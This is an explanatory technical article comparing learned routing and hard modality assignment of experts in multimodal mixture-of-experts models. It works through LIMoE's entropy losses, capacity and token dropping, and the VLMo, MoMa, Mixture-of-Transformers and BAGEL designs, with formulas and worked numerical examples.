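# Learned and Hard-Assigned Modality Experts in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts Models

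## How a mixture-of-experts model processes images and text

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, most often images and text. A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. The idea dates back to 1991, and several recent large models combine it with multimodal input. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3.5, Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and ERNIE 5.0 as examples in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*. Engineers building such a model can either reserve some experts for images and others for text, or leave all experts open to both and let training determine which experts process which inputs.

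### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

Most of these models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. A token is a small unit of input represented as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For text, a tokeniser splits the string into words and word fragments, and a learned table maps each one to a vector.

Images must also be converted into vectors of the model's standard width. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The pixel values of each patch are put in a single list, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of the required width. Another learned vector, the position embedding, marks the patch's location in the image. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and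 colleagues (2025) use images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so each image becomes 256 tokens, each made from 588 colour values.

Some models turn images into discrete codes instead. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) builds on Chameleon, an earlier model whose learned image tokeniser encodes a 512 by 512 pixel picture as 1,024 codes. The 8,192 possible codes are part of the same 65,536-entry vocabulary as the text tokens, so the model can generate image codes as well as read them.

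Both of these are early-fusion designs, in which image and text tokens enter one sequence and one network from the first layers on. In late fusion, a separate vision encoder processes the image first, and only its output joins the text. Zheng and colleagues classify Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 as early fusion, while DeepSeek-VL2 and Kimi K2.5 keep a vision encoder. The difference matters for any claim about experts, because under late fusion an entire other network has processed the image before an image token reaches its first expert. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion when training starts from scratch.

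Inside the transformer, every layer performs two steps on each token's vector $z$:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) only rescales the numbers. Attention adds to each token a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on their content. In a model that writes text, a text token can draw only on the tokens before it. Shukor and colleagues keep that rule for text but let the tokens of an image draw on one another in both directions. The feed-forward network (FFN) consists of two or three learned matrices with a non-linear function between them, and it processes each token separately.

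The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever attention has mixed into a token is therefore still there when the feed-forward step begins, and a token that gets nothing from the feed-forward step passes through it unchanged.

### One feed-forward network becomes many

The feed-forward network takes more computation than any other part of a transformer, as Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with $N$ feed-forward networks, called experts, each with its own weights, and adds a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token. Attention usually stays the same. This increases the model's capacity without a proportional increase in computation per token.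 The largest model of Zhou and colleagues has 143 billion parameters but uses 9.8 billion for any one token.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard form of the router. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$, which yields one raw score $h_i$ per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

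The layer then runs the $K$ experts with the highest $p_i$ and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Fedus and colleagues set $K$ to one. The router learns through the multiplication by $p_i$. Picking the top $K$ is a discrete choice that provides no gradient for training the router, but the weight $p_i$ on a chosen expert's output changes smoothly with $W_r$. If a larger contribution from that expert would have lowered the error, training raises its score for similar tokens.

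Many recent models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek, rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*. Without rescaling, a token whose probabilities are spread evenly across the experts would get a small output because most of the probability fell on experts that did not run. With $K=1$, the rescaled weight would always be one, so the router would learn nothing from the task. Some architectures also add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores.

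Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router, which chooses experts for each token separately. Qwen3-Omni, the model that ElKady and colleagues examined, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, so each token passes through 48 routers. The experts are numbered within each layer, and "expert 7" in one layer has no connection with "expert 7" in the next.

The formula has no term for modality, the kind of data a token comes from. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which image and text tokens go to the same pool and the router chooses experts using only each token's vector. If image and text tokens end up with different experts, the router must have separated them based on differences in their vectors.

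### Capacity, dropped tokens and balance

Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early receives more tokens, so it gets more training, improves, and then receives even more. This imbalance slows the model down, because experts often sit on different chips and the other chips must wait for the busiest one.

Many models therefore cap the number of tokens an expert may process in one batch, the group of sequences that the model handles together. For $K=1$, Fedus and colleagues define this expert capacity as

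$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 250 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to expert 1, that expert drops 150 of them. The dropped tokens skip the expert's computation, and the residual stream carries them unchanged to the next layer.

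When an expert is assigned more tokens than it can process, the usual rule favours tokens that come earlier in the sentence or batch, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022). An alternative, batch priority routing, favours tokens with higher routing scores. Programs often group the tokens in a multimodal batch by modality, so favouring earlier tokens can systematically favour one modality.

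How many tokens a model drops depends heavily on its set-up. Fedus and colleagues' models typically dropped under 1 per cent of tokens. Zhou and colleagues observed individual experts being assigned 20 to 40 per cent more tokens than they could process. The first figure is the loss over all tokens and the second is the overflow at the worst-hit experts, so both can be true. Some newer systems drop no tokens. *MASKerade* (2026), a method for converting an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, processes every assignment in training and in use.

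The common remedy for imbalance is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. Let $f_i$ be the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the router gives it. Fedus and colleagues add

$$\alpha \cdot N \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

to the training error, with $\alpha = 0.01$. With four experts in perfect balance every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is a quarter and the penalty equals $\alpha$. If one expert takes everything with full probability, the penalty is $4\alpha$. The shares $f_i$ are counts and give no slope, so the pressure works through $P_i$: the router lowers its scores for crowded experts and raises them for idle ones.

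The load-balancing loss can work against separation by modality. Suppose a model has four experts and nine in ten of its tokens come from images. An expert that took only text could carry at most 10 per cent of the load, but the loss aims for 25, so it keeps pushing image tokens into that expert. Balancing can also fail to protect text. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) found that a router could come within 0.5 per cent of the best score on one such loss while the model dropped every text token, because the far more numerous image tokens were perfectly balanced. ElKady and colleagues describe a trade-off in which experts collapse with too little balancing and lose their specialities with too much. Newer methods replace the extra loss with direct adjustments to the router's scores, but they still aim to spread tokens evenly across experts.

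### Choosing by token or by expert

All of this assumes token-choice routing. The router's scores form a table with a row for each token and a column for each expert. Token choice takes the $K$ highest scores in each row, so each token gets exactly $K$ experts, but the number of tokens per expert varies.

Zhou and colleagues introduced expert-choice routing, which assigns each expert its highest-scoring tokens instead of assigning each token its highest-scoring experts. Each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, $k = nc/e$, for $n$ tokens, $e$ experts and a capacity factor $c$. With 800 tokens, four experts and $c = 1$, each expert gets its 200 highest-scoring tokens. Because the load is always even, the model needs no balancing loss. In their tests, a model with expert-choice routing learned more than twice as fast as one with top-2 token choice.

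Tokens are then treated unevenly, because several experts may pick the same token and none may pick another, as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes. In a post about the method, Zhou (2022) reported that most tokens went to one or two experts, 23 per cent to three or four, and about 3 per cent to more than four. Zhou considers this a strength, arguing that harder tokens deserve more computation.

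Expert choice is difficult to use for text generation because whether an expert selects a token depends on every other token in the batch, including later words in the same sentence, which the model has not yet written. Lin and colleagues address this by training additional small routers after the main model is finished. These routers predict from a token's own vector whether an expert would have selected it, so the choices made in use are an approximation of those made in training.

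### Two tokens, one layer, two designs

In this example, a model receives a photograph of a dog followed by the caption "a brown dog on grass". We follow two tokens through one layer: a patch that shows the dog's ear, and the word "dog". The layer has four experts and runs one per token. The numbers are invented.

Attention comes first and works the same way in both designs. The patch draws on other patches. The word comes after the photograph, so it can draw on both the patches and the preceding words, and its vector may already contain information about the animal in the picture. Both vectors then go to the router.

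In the first design all four experts are open to both tokens. The raw scores are 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 0 for the patch, and 1.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 0 for the word. In the second design a fixed rule reserves experts 1 and 2 for images and experts 3 and 4 for text. The rule needs no scores, because the program knows which tokens came from the image. Each pair of experts then has a small router of its own. To keep the comparison simple, let the raw scores for the permitted experts be the same as before. The softmax gives these probabilities:

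| Token and design | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all experts open | **0.67** | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "dog", all experts open | **0.40** | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Patch, experts reserved | **0.82** | 0.18 | closed | closed |
| "dog", experts reserved | closed | closed | **0.73** | 0.27 |

When all experts are open, the ear and the word both go to expert 1. That expert may have become good at processing dogs in any form, or it may mostly handle images and have received the word only because of a ​small difference in scores, 0.40 against 0.33. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. A little more training could send the word to expert 3 instead. When the experts are reserved by modality, the word goes to expert 3 and can never go to expert 1, however high its score there would have been.

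In both designs, training sets the attention weights, the weights inside every expert and the router matrices, while engineers fix the number of experts, the value of $K$ and the capacity. The designs differ only in how the experts are divided between images and text. Under learned routing, also called modality-agnostic routing, any such division emerges during training. Under hard assignment, or modality-aware routing, engineers divide the experts in advance into expert groups, each reserved for one modality, and the router learns only how to distribute tokens within each group. This assignment also determines how the work is split between the groups. If nine tokens in ten come from images, the image experts, 1 and 2, do 90 per cent of the work, even if the load is perfectly balanced within each pair.

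The design that separates image and text processing more cleanly may well not be the easier one to inspect. Hard assignment gives the cleaner separation in the narrow sense that no text token ever enters an image expert. The contents still mix, however, because the token for "dog" has already taken in information from the photograph through attention before it reaches a text expert. Under hard assignment, an investigator knows which modality each expert handles, but not how one image expert differs from another. With a learned router, the investigator has to measure where tokens go, layer by layer. Those measurements reveal a grouping that the model arrived at in training, which may divide tokens by something other than modality.

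## Learned routing: how modality experts can form

The idea that a router can separate images from text without modality labels goes back to LIMoE (Language-Image Mixture of Experts), which Mustafa and colleagues trained at Google in 2022. They call it the first large-scale multimodal mixture-of-experts model and describe the "organic emergence" of modality-specific experts. Later papers use similar wording for their own models. Training LIMoE took more intervention than "organic" suggests, because the model performed badly until the researchers added losses that treat image tokens and text tokens separately.

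### One encoder for images and captions

LIMoE learns to match images with their captions. Most earlier systems for this task, such as CLIP, use separate networks for images and text, while LIMoE uses a single transformer for both. Image patches and word pieces pass through separate input layers first, but nothing in the transformer's input marks a token as image or text. In the standard models, every second layer is a mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, and each token goes to one of them.

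At the end, the model averages the token vectors of each image into one vector and does the same for each caption. A last matrix for each modality maps these averages to vectors $u$ for images and $v$ for captions. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the contrastive loss of pair $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/T}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\langle u_k, v_j\rangle/T}}$$

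The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and $T$ is a learned number that sets how strongly differences between dot products affect the loss. The left-hand term falls as an image gets closer to its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term falls as a caption gets closer to its own image relative to the other images. The main runs used batches of about 16,000 pairs, so each image's caption was compared with roughly 16,000 others.

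In LIMoE, a patch attends only to patches of the same image, and a word only to words of the same caption. Before the loss, an image and its caption interact only by competing for expert capacity. The vector for "dog" therefore contains information only from the caption when it reaches the router, whereas in the earlier early-fusion example it could already contain information about the photograph.

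In LIMoE, image and text vectors come from different input layers and never mix, which probably makes the router's task easier. The router multiplies each vector by a matrix, so it can separate the two groups if they differ consistently along some direction. Finding modality experts in LIMoE is therefore weak evidence that they will also form under early fusion.

### How balanced experts can drop the text

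Captions in LIMoE are 16 tokens long and images are much longer, so most of the experiments had 3 to 17 image tokens for every text token. Mustafa and colleagues ran most of their ablations (experiments that add or remove one component) with 196 image tokens and 16 text tokens per image-text pair, so text made up 7.5 per cent of the total. With 32 experts, an even split of all 212 tokens gives each expert 6.6 tokens per pair.

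Suppose the router sends all the text to one expert and spreads the patches evenly over the other 31. The text expert then receives 2.4 times an equal share of the tokens. If its capacity is only an equal share, it drops almost 60 per cent of the text.

The usual balancing losses hardly register this. LIMoE's importance loss adds up the routing probabilities that each expert $e$ receives over the whole batch, and then measures how uneven the totals are:

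$$\text{imp}_e = \sum_{x} p_e(x), \qquad \Omega_{\text{imp}} = \left(\frac{\text{std}(\text{imp})}{\text{mean}(\text{imp})}\right)^2$$

Perfect balance gives zero. If the router is certain about every token, the example above gives 0.06, while sending every token of both kinds to one expert would give 31. Fixing the text routing would therefore improve the training objective very little, even though the model is losing most of the text.

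A companion term, the load loss, applies the same formula to a smoothed count of the tokens assigned to each expert. Mustafa and colleagues call the two terms the classic losses. Both come from V-MoE, an earlier image-only mixture-of-experts model, which therefore had no minority modality.

LIMoE performed poorly when trained with the classic losses alone. In a zero-shot test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a model encodes the category names as captions and picks the one closest to each photograph. Trained this way, LIMoE got 17.5 per cent right, while an ordinary one-tower transformer without experts, trained on the same number of examples, got 49.8 per cent.

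Modality-specific experts formed in the failed set-up but did not last, because the router often changed which experts it assigned to each modality, and the share of text tokens that any expert processed stayed low.

### Two entropy losses for each modality

The remedy uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \log p_e$$

Entropy is zero if one expert has all the probability, and it reaches $\log E$ if all $E$ experts have equal shares. For each modality $m$, with $n_m$ tokens in the batch, Mustafa and colleagues define

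$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} H\big(p_m(\text{experts}\mid x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = -H(\tilde p_m)$$

where $\tilde p_m$ is the average of the router's probabilities over all tokens of that modality. The local loss is low when the router is confident about each individual token. The global loss is low when the tokens of one modality, taken together, use many experts.

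The local loss on its own made one problem worse. When the researchers added it for text, the router stopped changing its mind but sent all the text to a single expert, and even fewer text tokens got through. The global loss counteracts this. Pushing 16 text tokens towards an even spread over 32 experts would be excessive, though, so the researchers gave the global loss a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Omega^{\tau}_{\text{global}} = \max\{0,\; \tau - H(\tilde p_m)\}$$

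Once the entropy reaches $\tau$, the loss is zero. With $\tau = \log S$, the text must be routed to at least $S$ experts to avoid a penalty, so Mustafa and colleagues call $S$ a "soft minimum".

Take $S = 4$, so that $\tau = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, and consider five ways of routing the text:

| How the router treats text tokens | Local loss | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about each token, all on one expert | 0 | 1.39 |
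| Certain, half on each of two experts | 0 | 0.69 |
| Certain, a quarter on each of four experts | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, split 40/30/10/10/10 per cent over five experts | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided, each token's probability split evenly over the same four experts | 1.39 | 0 |

When all text goes to one expert, the local loss is at its minimum but the global penalty is at its maximum, $\log S$. Confident routing spread evenly over four experts removes the penalty, and so does an uneven split over five, whose entropy is 1.42. In practice, LIMoE learned an uneven split, with text spread over more than $S$ experts. The undecided router in the last row shows why the global loss alone isn't enough either. Its average routing looks ideally diverse, but a tiny change in the weights could send any of the tokens to a different expert.

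The two losses have a common interpretation. Leaving the threshold aside, their sum is the negative of the mutual information between tokens and experts within one modality:

$$\text{MI}_m = H(\tilde p_m) - \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} H\big(p_m(\text{experts}\mid x_i)\big)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another, in this case how far a token's content determines its expert. It is zero if all text goes to one expert, because the token's content then makes no difference. It is also zero for the undecided router, and $\log 4$ for the even, confident split over four experts.

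None of these formulas compares text with images, so text could spread over four experts already full of patches without penalty. Mustafa and colleagues also tried a loss that does compare them, based on the mutual information between experts and modalities. With two modalities, the mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the average expert distributions of images and text, so minimising the loss directly pushes them onto different experts. This loss needs no thresholds and replaces the four entropy terms with one. Zero-shot accuracy was 1.5 per cent worse, and accuracy with ten labelled images per category was 0.1 per cent worse. They kept the entropy losses, which don't directly encourage separation.

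### Which tokens an expert drops

LIMoE also depends on batch priority routing, which here ranks tokens by their highest routing probability. The local loss pushes that probability close to one for text, which moves text tokens up the ranking. In later layers, however, the model often ranks some image patches above text tokens.

The entropy losses were not enough without batch priority routing. Zero-shot accuracy was about 57 per cent with it, 37.6 per cent when the model dropped tokens at random, and 17.8 per cent when it always placed image tokens first, which is no better than with the classic losses. A run that placed text first reached 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 categories, but it also used a lower text threshold, so the ordering may not explain all of the difference.

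The local loss pushes nearly all of a token's probability onto one expert, so any other experts run for that token contribute almost nothing. This matters for larger models, most of which run several experts per token. Mustafa and colleagues changed the loss so that the probability could spread over the chosen $K$ experts. They also had to change the priority score to the sum of the top $K$ probabilities, because a token that divides its probability among five experts would otherwise get a low score. With both changes, accuracy rose from 55.5 per cent with one expert per token to 61.0 per cent with five. With one version of the new loss and the old priority score, it fell to 11.7 per cent.

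### Which losses were needed

Counting the two entropy losses for each modality, Mustafa and colleagues had seven candidate losses, and they trained models with more than a hundred combinations. For each loss they compared the best model that included it with the best that did not:

| Loss | Best zero-shot accuracy without it | Best with it |
|---|---|---|
| Local entropy, text | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Global entropy, text | 54.3% | 56.2% |
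| Local entropy, images | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Global entropy, images | 56.0% | 56.2% |

These are the best results from large groups of runs, so they understate how badly a typical model did without the text losses. Both losses were necessary for text, but applying the local loss to images made results worse, so the final recipe applies it only to text. The global loss had almost no effect on images because patches already spread over so many experts that their entropy nearly always stayed above the threshold, leaving the loss inactive.

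The scarcity of text tokens only partly explains why text needs the entropy losses. When Mustafa and colleagues enlarged the patches until each image had 16 tokens, as many as a caption, the losses still raised zero-shot accuracy from 26.8 to 40.7 per cent. The gain was larger with 196 image tokens, from 17.5 to 57.2 per cent. The researchers leave open whether text and images simply route differently.

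They also varied the text threshold by changing $S$. The number of experts handling most of the text closely followed $S$. With $S$ between 6.5 and 32, the researchers could choose roughly how many experts processed text with little effect on accuracy, which ended between 55.0 and 58.3 per cent in every run. Training became erratic at $S = 2.5$ and $S = 4$, with accuracy ranging from 16.7 to 55.7 per cent. Setting $S = 1$ makes the threshold zero, which switches the loss off, and accuracy was then about 54 per cent.

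### How much of this is emergent?

LIMoE's modality experts are emergent in the modest sense that nobody assigns them. Its router receives no modality label and can send any token to any expert. A stronger definition would require that nothing in training refer to modality, and the final version of LIMoE doesn't meet it. Calculating its losses requires knowing which tokens are text, and the local loss applies only to text.

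Modality experts formed even under the classic losses, which ignore modality, and this limits what the objection can prove. The tendency to separate is therefore emergent even in the strong sense. The per-modality losses made the separation stable enough to be useful. The researchers largely fixed the number of text experts through their choice of threshold, so it would be misleading to present that number as a discovery about how much capacity language needs.

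Training still had to determine which experts in each layer would handle text, which words each would get, and whether they would also handle patches. The threshold may even work against separating the modalities. In the ablation models, $S$ was 9. If every expert carries an equal load, nine experts process about 60 tokens per image-caption pair, but the caption has only 16, so nearly three-quarters of the tokens these "text experts" process must be patches. The proportion is almost the same for the largest LIMoE model, which had about 27 image tokens per text token and a soft minimum of four text experts. Loads are never perfectly equal, but this estimate is consistent with the finding, covered later, that many of LIMoE's experts process both modalities.

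Zheng and colleagues classify LIMoE as a model with emergent specialisation and call its losses modality-aware, and both descriptions are accurate. Mustafa and colleagues also tried separate expert pools, which needed no entropy losses, so letting the router divide the experts between modalities made the training recipe more complicated.

The experts specialised strongly enough to cause a practical problem in the zero-shot test. The model encodes all the category names first and then all the photographs, so a text-only batch goes to the few experts that take text, while each expert's capacity is set as if all 32 shared the work. To avoid dropping large numbers of tokens, the researchers gave every expert 16 times the usual capacity during evaluation.

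### Later models without per-modality losses

LIMoE's difficulties might suggest that learned routing always needs losses of this kind. Several later models do without them.

*Aria* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads images and text in one sequence and generates text. In each expert layer, every token uses six of 64 routed experts, plus two shared experts. The researchers found that balancing the load across so many individual experts was too restrictive, so they balanced it only between groups of eight. They also added a z-loss, which keeps the router's raw scores from growing too large. Neither the load balancing nor the z-loss refers to modality, but experts that mostly process images still appeared in most layers.

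Aria's training began with 6.4 trillion text tokens and added images only in the second stage. By then, the router had already divided text among all the experts, so Aria's visual experts must have formed from experts that had been processing text. LIMoE's experts, in contrast, processed both modalities from the beginning.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) provides a cleaner case because it trains its model on mixed data from scratch. The 13.5-billion-parameter model has 256 experts per layer and an ordinary load-balancing loss. The paper states that modality specialisation "emerges naturally" and that the design imposes no human priors on how capacity is divided between modalities. Its evidence is that more experts specialised in text than in images despite the balancing loss.

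That evidence is weaker than it looks. A balancing loss evens out the number of tokens per expert without setting the number of experts per modality. If experts were perfectly separated and equally loaded, the share of text experts would equal the share of text tokens in the training data, which engineers choose. Images also enter this model through SigLIP 2, a vision encoder that other researchers had already trained, so patches and words differ before they reach the first router. Human choices therefore still influence how experts are divided between modalities, although much less directly than LIMoE's threshold does.

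Unlike LIMoE, both models let text attend to images. So do the early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues, who found clear modality experts in the versions with learned routing, especially in the early layers. Modality experts can evidently form even when attention doesn't keep text and image tokens separate.

Contrastive training, LIMoE's own objective, can also work without the entropy losses if the router is already good. *MoEMB* (Cui, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) started from two Qwen3.5 models with 256 routed experts per layer and trained them to match queries with images, videos and documents. It tested load-balancing and z-losses, a loss that pushes conflicting tasks onto different experts, and routers that receive a description of the task. Freezing the router gave the best results. This result is limited evidence about how modality experts form, because a frozen router can't learn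 a new division. Any preferences it has for images or text come from Qwen3.5's original training.

The same caution applies to studies that examine only a finished model. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) measured which experts image and text tokens activate in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and concluded that modality specialisation emerges naturally in pretrained models. Activation counts can show that the experts are specialised, but calling the specialisation emergent in the strong sense also requires knowing which losses and data mixture produced it, and whether it was there before anyone adjusted them.

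## Hard assignment: experts reserved for images or text

Hard assignment began slightly before LIMoE, with *VLMo* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which gave each transformer layer one feed-forward network for images and another for text. A fixed rule, rather than a learned router, sent every token to the network for its modality. Later designs put several experts in each group or also separated the attention weights by modality. Because text always has its own experts, none of these models needs LIMoE's entropy losses.

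### One feed-forward network per modality

Bao and colleagues designed VLMo both to search for images and to answer questions about them. Image search works best if the model encodes images and captions separately, because it can then compute and store all the image vectors in advance. To answer a question about an image, the model has to process the two together. VLMo can encode images and text either way because all tokens share the attention weights and only the feed-forward step depends on modality.

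Besides its vision and language experts, VLMo has a vision-language expert in its upper layers (the top two of 12 in the smaller model and the top three of 24 in the larger). In those layers, all tokens go to this expert when the input contains both an image and text. For example, the word "dog" in a caption goes to the language expert in the top layer if the caption is the only input, but to the vision-language expert if the photograph is included. The rule depends on the token's modality, the layer, and whether the other modality is present. More generally, a hard rule can use any information about a token that is available before the layer runs.

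Bao and colleagues found that the mixed vision-language expert improved accuracy on NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. An ordinary transformer got 78.8 per cent right, one with separate vision and language experts got 79.6, and one that also had the mixed expert got 80.1. The differences are small, but each score is an average over three runs, and retrieval scores rose in the same order.

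Separate experts also let the researchers train the expert for one modality without changing the other. They took attention weights and a vision expert from a model trained only on images, froze both, and trained the language expert on text alone. They then trained everything together on image-text pairs. Adding the text stage raised accuracy on NLVR2 from 80.3 to 82.1 per cent.

In *Image as a Foreign Language*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) enlarged the design to 40 layers and 1.9 billion parameters in a model called BEiT-3. The vision experts total 692 million parameters, as do the language experts. The shared attention has 317 million, and the vision-language experts in the top three layers have 52 million. Nearly three-quarters of the parameters are reserved for either images or text. The model uses about a billion parameters when it processes images alone.

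### MoMa: several experts per modality

With one expert per modality, all images go through the same feed-forward network, whatever they show. MoMa replaces each modality's single expert with a group of experts and adds a learned router within each group. It builds on Chameleon, an early-fusion model that predicts the next token in a mixed sequence of words and image codes.

Routing therefore has two steps, a fixed one by modality and a learned one within the group. For $m$ text experts and $n$ image experts, Lin and colleagues define the output as

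$$y = \begin{cases} \sum_{j=1}^{m} g^{\mathcal{T}}(x)_j \, \text{FFN}^{\mathcal{T}}_j(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a text token} \\[4pt] \sum_{j=1}^{n} g^{\mathcal{I}}(x)_j \, \text{FFN}^{\mathcal{I}}_j(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an image token} \end{cases}$$

The weight $g^{\mathcal{M}}(x)_j$ equals $\text{Sigmoid}(x W_g^{\mathcal{M}})_j$ if expert $j$ selects the token, and zero otherwise. Each modality $\mathcal{M}$ has its own router matrix $W_g^{\mathcal{M}}$.

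MoMa uses expert-choice routing within each group, so every expert takes an equal share of that modality's tokens. If a batch contains 600 image tokens and 200 text tokens, and each group has four experts, every image expert takes 150 tokens and every text expert takes 50. Tokens compete only with others of the same modality, so image tokens can't crowd out text as they did in LIMoE. A text token can still lose out to other text tokens and get no expert.

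The sigmoid turns each raw score into a number between zero and one independently of the other scores. In the earlier example, the raw scores of "dog" for the two text experts were 1.0 and 0. A softmax would turn these into 0.73 and 0.27, which must add up to one. A sigmoid gives 0.73 and 0.50, because a high score for one expert doesn't lower the score for the other. This suits expert choice, where several experts may select the same token.

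When generating output, the model uses the additional routers described earlier, which Lin and colleagues call auxiliary routers. Each expert group has one in every layer, a two-layer network that estimates how likely each expert would have been to select a token. For their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained these routers for 10,000 steps after 120,000 steps of main training. A token goes to every expert whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5, and the main router supplies only the weights $g$.

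To find out where tokens go in a running MoMa model, an investigator therefore has to record the decisions of the auxiliary routers, which may differ from those made in training. The difference can arise only in the second step, because the first step is the same in training and in use.

Lin and colleagues also found that training works better when the routers are added later. A router divides the space of token vectors among the experts, but early in training those vectors have little useful structure. The researchers therefore trained a model with one expert per modality, as in VLMo, for 10,000 steps. They then copied each expert several times to form a group and added the routers, a procedure known as upcycling. The copies start out identical, so random noise in the router's scores helps them to specialise. In a variant of MoMa that also lets tokens skip whole layers, upcycling after 10,000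 steps gave a 1.2-fold saving in computation over training from scratch. Waiting until 20,000 steps reduced the saving to 1.16-fold.

Designers choose the size of each group before training. With eight experts, Lin and colleagues tried four for each modality, six for text and two for images, and seven for text and one for images. All three versions ended with similar losses, although text generally benefited from more experts and images gained little beyond two. The six-and-two split had a slightly lower average loss, but the researchers chose four and four because their data contained about as many text tokens as image tokens, so an equal split spread the work about evenly across the chips.

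### Mixture-of-Transformers: separate attention weights too

In VLMo and MoMa, image and text tokens still share attention weights. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives each modality its own attention weights and layer normalisations as well. One reason was that vectors in an ordinary transformer trained on text, images and speech already clustered by modality, even though its design treated all three the same way.

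Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yield a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. In Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT), these matrices depend on the token's modality $m_i$:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q^{m_i}, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K^{m_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V^{m_i}$$

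$$a_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O^{m_i}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. The sum over $j$ includes tokens of every modality, which is why Liang and colleagues call the attention global. When the word "dog" attends to the patch that shows the dog's ear, text matrices produce the query and image matrices produce the key and the value. Outside the embedding tables, each learned weight processes only one modality. Each modality therefore has, in effect, its own complete transformer, and the transformers exchange information only through this sum.

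MoT has no learned router and runs the same amount of computation per token as an ordinary transformer. With 7 billion active parameters, it matched an ordinary model on text and images using 55.8 per cent of the training computation. In tests on a smaller model, separate feed-forward networks for text and images brought the largest gain, especially for images. Separating the query, key and value matrices as well saved about another third of the computation for images and a tenth for text. Separate layer normalisations made almost no further difference.

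This conflicts with VLMo, where accuracy on NLVR2 fell from 80.1 to 78.9 per cent when Bao and colleagues separated the attention weights in all but the top layers. The amount of data may explain the difference. VLMo's main training set had about 10 million image-text pairs, and its ablation models started from a network already trained on images, whereas MoT learned from scratch on roughly 250 billion tokens. Shared attention weights may help a model align words with pictures when it has few pairs to learn from. Neither group tested this explanation, and VLMo's figures are task accuracy after further training, while MoT's are prediction losses.

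MoT can also be combined with groups of experts. Liang and colleagues replaced the text feed-forward network with four experts and left the image side unchanged. Performance on text improved further, and performance on images stayed about the same.

### BAGEL: a division by function

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the MoT design in BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active, and consists of two complete transformers joined by attention. However, BAGEL's fixed rule doesn't separate images from text.

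BAGEL can represent the same photograph in two ways. A vision transformer (ViT) produces tokens that capture what the picture shows, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses its pixels into tokens that the model uses to generate or edit images. A "generation expert" processes the VAE tokens, while an "understanding expert" processes the ViT tokens and all the text. BAGEL therefore uses the same weights for text and ViT tokens, but a separate set for VAE tokens, even when the ViT and VAE tokens come from the same photograph.

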